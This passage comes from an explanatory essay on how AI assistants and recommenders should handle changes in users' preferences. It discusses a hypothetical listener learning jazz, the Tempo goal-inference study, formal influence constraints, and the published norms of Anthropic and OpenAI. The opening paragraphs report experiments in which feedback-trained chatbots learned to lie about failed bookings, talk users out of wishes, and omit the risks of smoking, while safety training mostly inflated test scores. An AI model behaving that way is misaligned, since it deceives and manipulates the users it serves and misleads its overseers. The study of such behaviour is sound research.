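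In another setting, a chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had worked or to talk them out of going, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The second tactic is a small-scale version of the problem of making people easier to please, because the chatbot tried to weaken a preference it couldn't satisfy.

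In a third setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If they tried it, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned not to mention the risks. Of the three settings, this comes closest to a model changing someone's taste and then being rewarded for the change, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic.

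Nobody's preferences changed in these experiments, because the users were simulated and the researchers had decided how they would respond. The results show that training on feedback can teach a model to influence its users selectively. They don't show how easily real people's tastes would shift, or how common such influence is in current assistants, which are far more capable and whose developers use many other sources of training data. Williams and colleagues expect more powerful training methods to make manipulation more effective.

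The attempted remedies were only partly successful. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

### Measuring a change that someone asked for

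Franklin and colleagues called in 2022 for experiments that vary people's abilities, behaviour and surroundings and measure the effect on their preferences as the main outcome. Studies of AI influence have mostly measured other outcomes, such as opinions, purchases or signs of regret. The PEACH coaching trial measured changes that people had asked a chatbot to help them make, but these were changes in personality traits, not preferences.

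An experiment on Mira's kind of change would begin by asking people which tastes they want to acquire. It could then randomly assign those who wanted to love jazz either to an open course or to their usual playlists. A third group could agree in advance that the service might reorder their music without telling them when. After some months, the researchers would withdraw the help, see what people chose without it, and ask whether they stood by any change.

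If the course led more people to love jazz than the hidden reordering did, designers would have a practical reason to prefer open help. If both methods worked equally well and left people equally pleased, people's later choices and approval wouldn't show which method the service had used. To tell whether a new taste was self-directed, the assistant would then need a record of what the person had asked for and what the assistant had done.

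## Learners that ask why a preference changed

With such a record and people's own explanations, a learner could try to work out why a preference changed as well as in which direction.

### Updating on Mira's answer

Suppose the assistant notices that Mira now picks jazz 80% of the time. It starts with a 50% probability that she deliberately changed her preference and a 30% probability that she discovered one she already had. The remaining 20% goes to a lapse, in which she plays jazz out of pride but still prefers pop. The assistant asks why she has been playing so much jazz, and she says she has been working at it. Its designers estimate that people give this sort of answer 80% of the time after a deliberate change, 30% after a discovery and 10% during a lapse. The learner updates on her answer just as it would on a choice:

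| Explanation | Before her answer | Chance of this answer | Product | After her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate change | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Discovery | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Lapse | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Mira's answer makes the learner more confident both that she prefers jazz now and that she preferred pop in week three. Jazz is now 1.4 ahead of pop unless the change is a lapse, and it was 1.4 behind in week three unless the change is a discovery. Averaged over the three explanations, jazz's present lead rises from 0.84 to 1.29, and its week-three deficit grows from 0.56 to 0.91. A learner with a single reward function can't become more confident of both preferences, because it has to treat evidence for one as evidence against the other.

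How the learner should use her old data depends on why her choices changed. If she changed her preference deliberately, the learner should keep the choices from her first ten weeks, with their dates, but stop using them to choose between pop and jazz tonight. It can still use them to pick pop songs when she asks for pop. If she made a discovery, the old choices show that she underestimated unfamiliar music, which is a reason to play her more of it. If she had a lapse, she still prefers pop, and the learner should discount her recent jazz choices instead.

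The assistant doesn't have to commit to one explanation. It can play jazz, keep the old data in case it is wrong, and ask again before doing anything costly, such as buying a two-year concert subscription.

Self-report can easily mislead a learner whose designers misjudge how people answer. Someone who plays jazz out of pride may be very willing to say they have been working at it. If 80% of such people would say so, the probability of a lapse after Mira's answer is 25%, higher than before she spoke. Her private listening could correct the error. If pride affects her only when others can see her history, she would pick jazz in private 20% of the time during a lapse and 80% otherwise. A single jazz track in private mode would then cut the probability of a lapse from 25% to under 8%.

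Mira also can't report causes she doesn't know about. If the service had been reordering her playlist without telling her, she could still honestly say that she had been working at it. The learner would need to include hidden influence as a fourth explanation and check its own logs for evidence of it.

### What recommenders miss

Most recommenders don't look for evidence of this kind. Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that they frustrate people's higher-order preferences by design, because they rely on behaviour that reveals very little about those preferences. In one example, a person scrolls past one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. They may like such videos, or the video may have caught their eye although they consider it a waste of time. They may have hated it, or stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking. A recommender that sees only the twelve seconds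 will probably show them similar videos in every case.

Brown also quotes a simplified version of the formula platforms use to rank posts. It adds up predicted reactions, counting a share ten times as much as a like, and subtracts points for clickbait and low-quality news. It has no term for whether people want to be the kind of person who watches these posts.

As evidence that this matters, Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set hard-to-override limits on their own screen time. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day overall. The experiment also suggests a qualification to Brown's argument, because setting a limit is behaviour too, and the researchers could learn from it something about what people wanted to want. Recommenders might learn more from behaviour if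 they gave people more ways to express these wishes, such as a "help me practise this" button.

Brown's own proposals give people more control. Platforms could survey their users, let them choose feeds from outside providers, or let them tell a conversational recommender what they want. One objection is that most people ignore the controls they already have. Brown replies that the evidence covers only existing controls, such as asking to see fewer posts of a certain kind, and may not apply to a system people can talk to.

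Control could also prevent useful surprises. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. If she had specified everything she wanted, she might never have seen them. Brown therefore also wants recommenders to explain their recommendations, so that people can tell what a recommendation implies about them. In an invented case, Farah considers herself a progressive Muslim but keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and distances herself from her relatives, but she was shown the posts because of the neighbourhood she lives in. "Users like you enjoyed this" would not have helped her, because "like you" could refer to her habits or her address. Mira could make the same mistake if the assistant played her jazz because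 it was popular in her city.

Asking people about their wishes may also create those wishes. Brown describes a frustrated lawyer who begins to want to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. If the assistant asks Mira whether she would like to love jazz, her wish may begin with the question. The wish can still become her own, but the assistant should record who raised the subject.

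### Building a picture of goals with the user

*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called Tempo that infers people's long-term goals from screenshots of their computer use and lets them correct the results. Tempo groups what it observes into four levels. Operations, such as a single search, make up purposeful actions, and related actions make up recurring activities. Activities serve "strivings", the pursuits a person returns to across many projects. If someone compares house prices in another city and looks up its schools, Tempo might infer that they want to live somewhere cheaper. The person could change this goal to building a stable home for a growing family, and Tempo would use the correction from then on.

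Before observation starts, users answer twelve questions about topics such as their responsibilities, recent changes in their lives and priorities. They aren't asked to list their goals, so Tempo still has to infer them.

Fourteen people ran Tempo on their laptops for a week and then rated the goals it had inferred. They rated 80% of the goals positively for accuracy, but two simpler versions of the system did almost as well, at 79%. The background answers made more difference. With them, 87% of goals scored positively for matching people's priorities, compared with 73% without them. When participants could trace a goal down through activities and actions, 93% said Tempo's reasoning was transparent enough, compared with 43% when they saw only goals and screenshots. The two views showed different sets of goals, however, so the layout may not explain the whole difference.

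The trial also showed several ways self-report can go wrong. Tempo sometimes relied too heavily on the background answers, and one participant had to point out that they were not becoming a software engineer. Some people behaved differently because they knew they were being monitored, working harder than usual or blocking WhatsApp. Several found the inferred goals validating and so accepted them without checking the evidence. Others knew that a goal was wrong but couldn't say what the right one was, and wanted Tempo to suggest alternatives.

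A system like this could connect Mira's repeated listening, her reading about jazz and her concert searches to a single project. But a week is too short to show whether it would detect a change in her goals, and its design could cause trouble if they did change. Once a user edits a goal, Tempo never changes it without permission. This would stop a few evenings of pop from erasing "learning to love jazz", but if Mira gave up the project and forgot to update the entry, Tempo would keep treating it as her goal, which would be a mild form of reward lock-in. Sapkota and colleagues suggest that future systems could ask people to revisit old goals.

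The other feature is a prototype coach that looks for goals the user is paying less attention to than before. When one of the researchers was busy with a deadline, the coach pointed out that they were spending less time on relationships and suggested phoning someone back home. This is good advice if the neglect is a lapse, but if the person had chosen to move on from the goal, it would push them back towards it. The coach should therefore first ask whether the change was deliberate.

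Learning more about people's reasons also reduces their privacy. An organised account of someone's motives may be more sensitive than any single screenshot, and Sapkota and colleagues recommend protecting it as carefully as login details.

### Limits on how an assistant may change someone

A learner that understands why Mira's preference changed still needs rules about which changes it may help cause. Kanwal and Tran propose that an assistant should try to improve a person's wellbeing, as best it can estimate it, within five constraints. They present these as a starting point and do not set numerical limits or run experiments. In their notation, θ_t is the person's preferences at time t, from passing wants to lasting values, and τ is the course of events up to a final time T.

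Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's different kinds of preference:

Σ γ^t · D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε_coh

Here D_coh measures the conflict in situation s_t, γ can give less weight to later conflict, and ε_coh is the most conflict the assistant may allow. Suppose Mira has one unit of conflict in every week that she prefers pop but wishes she loved jazz, and that γ is 1. Over 30 weeks, playing only pop produces 30 units, while a ten-week jazz course produces 10, so the constraint favours the course. But talking her out of her wish in the first week would produce only 1 unit. In Kanwal and Tran's example, someone changes a short-term goal to fit a deeper commitment, but the formula would be equally satisfied if the commitment changed to fit the goal.

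Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the person would be when they look back:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

The person's final preferences, θ_T, determine the judgement. Mira passes after a course she asked for, but she might also pass if the service had secretly changed her taste, because the influence could have produced her approval. The result depends on what she compares the events with, since D_refl is high if she would prefer a readily available alternative. She may prefer the secret reordering to never having loved jazz, but not to a course the service could have openly offered her. Kanwal and Tran do not specify which parts of the past count as changeable in this comparison.

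The choice of T matters too, because if it falls on an evening in week five when Mira is tired of practising, she might not endorse the course she asked for. The paper mentions that the assistant could require endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment, and could also check the wishes she recorded at the start.

Bounded influence compares the person's expected preferences under the assistant's policy, π, with those under a baseline policy, π₀:

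Δ(t) = distance between expected θ_t under π and expected θ_t under π₀

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t

B is a budget for total influence. Suppose Mira would remain a pop lover without help, and the course raises jazz's lead from −1.4 to +1.4 in ten equal weekly steps of 0.28. By the end of the course, Δ(t) is 2.8 and the total is 15.4. Every later week adds another 2.8, because she still differs from the person she would have been. The total reaches 71.4 after 30 weeks. With a budget of 50, the assistant would exceed its limit in week 23, thirteen weeks after it finished teaching her, simply because she still loved jazz. If it planned for the full 30 weeks, it would have to refuse the course or lead her back to pop.

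Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline. If δ_max is 1, Mira's course breaks the limit in week four, and the same change spread over ten years would still break it eventually. To limit speed, the constraint would need to cap how much Δ(t) grows from one week to the next. The course would then satisfy any cap of at least 0.28.

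The constraints can also conflict. With a coherence limit of 15 and an influence budget of 50, the assistant can neither play only pop for 30 weeks nor teach Mira jazz. Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD for often recommending inaction, but their influence constraint also tends to favour inaction when the baseline is no intervention.

Kanwal and Tran allow for other baselines. A teaching system, for example, could be compared with what a human tutor would do. With a human jazz teacher as the baseline, Mira's course would use almost none of the budget. But the secret reordering would use equally little if it changed her taste at the same rate, because the formula measures only where her preferences end up each week. Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable when someone's existing path involves harm such as addiction. That baseline would count helping the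 contented addict to quit as influence and leaving them alone as none.

Epistemic integrity requires that the assistant should not be expected to increase factual errors in beliefs that shape what a person wants:

expected error of a belief at t + 1 ≤ its error at t

This test may do more to separate the course from the secret reordering. Mira might see jazz rising in her playlist, wrongly believe that it reflects her own choices, and start to think of herself as a jazz lover. The reordering fails the test if that false belief influences her taste, while the course passes if what it teaches her is true.

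The final constraint, empowerment, has no formula. When the assistant is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open. For Mira, this means keeping pop easy to find and letting her stop after any lesson.

Bounded influence could be repaired by counting only influence that Mira didn't ask for. The assistant could then teach her jazz without using up its budget, while the secret reordering would still count in full. But the assistant would need a record of her requests and a way to tell whether she made them freely, so it would again need the tests of autonomy.

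### Norms for the role of an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that designers start with what makes a good assistant. The assistant would still learn each person's preferences, but norms for its role would determine how it should help. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't pretend to be certain about what someone wants, or assume that preferences from one part of their life apply to another. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without deciding for them which is best. It lets people's values change through exploration, reflection, deliberate effort or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects the interests of others.

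Under these norms, Mira's assistant can help with her project when she asks and play jazz once she loves it. As with ParetoUD, the assistant doesn't have to compare satisfaction across outlooks. The norms can also distinguish cases with identical reward numbers, such as Bob with the conspiracy theories and Diana with her personal trainer, because they can depend on honesty and on what each person asked for.

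Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept only "normatively acceptable" ways for preferences to change. Designers must still work out which ways those are, so the proposal doesn't replace the tests of autonomy. A defender of the corruption view could even propose a norm that assistants should preserve people's original tastes. That norm would need its own defence, and it would conflict with the freedom to change that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider part of good assistance.

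Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal changes who has to agree on what, because the people affected by AI systems would negotiate the norms together. People who disagree about whether Mira has a true preference could still agree that an assistant shouldn't secretly alter her taste, just as clients with different aims can agree on what a good accountant does, but they would probably find it much harder to agree about the contented addict.

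### What developers' published rules require

Some developers already publish norms for their assistants. Nolan's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (2026) reported in January that Anthropic was replacing a simple list of principles with a new "constitution" for Claude. Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to consider their long-term wellbeing. It accepts forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should treat the request differently if the person has said they want to improve.

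Mira has said the equivalent about jazz, so an assistant following these rules should help her learn to hear more in the music, not just play whatever keeps her listening. Askell and Carlsmith also tell Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. An assistant that kept playing pop because it treated her love of jazz as inauthentic would be hard to reconcile with this guidance.

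Whether someone *would* endorse their reliance is a hypothetical question, and the contented addict might endorse relying on almost anything that supplied the drug. The constitution separately guards against hidden influence by saying that Claude should suspect it is manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable telling them how it is influencing them, or if it expects they would be upset to find out. The parent whom the government covertly pressured into adopting might not be upset, since they love their child. But the government would presumably have been uncomfortable telling them beforehand, so the first part of the test could identify the manipulation even if the parent later approved of the result.

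OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's equivalent document, which puts more emphasis on instructions. Under a "chain of command", the model follows instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and when these conflict, the instructions with more authority take priority. OpenAI values people's autonomy, so it doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society. It also says it aims to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the service that doesn't benefit them. When it announced an earlier version of the Model Spec in 2025, OpenAI wrote that models should help people make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda.

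The Model Spec distinguishes between defaults that can adapt to context and those that only an explicit instruction can override. A model may adjust its tone to suit the conversation, for example, but should depart from its default of objectivity only if the user asks. OpenAI explains that this keeps the shift visible. The same distinction could be useful for preferences. An assistant could, without asking, follow small changes in which jazz records Mira plays, but wait for her explicit request before trying to change which genres she likes.

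If Mira is tired and asks for pop halfway through her project, an assistant that obeys her latest instruction will play pop. An assistant that considers what she would endorse on reflection might remind her of the project first, though it should still play pop if she insists, because the choice is hers. Ranking instructions by who gave them would need a further rule here, since both the plan and the request came from Mira. The constitution relies mainly on Claude's judgement, so Claude can consider how tired she is and how much the project matters to her, but its behaviour is harder to predict.

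Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents intend. OpenAI also says the Model Spec covers the model and not the whole product, which includes features such as memory. Rules for the model may therefore not stop an outdated note in memory from influencing its recommendations.
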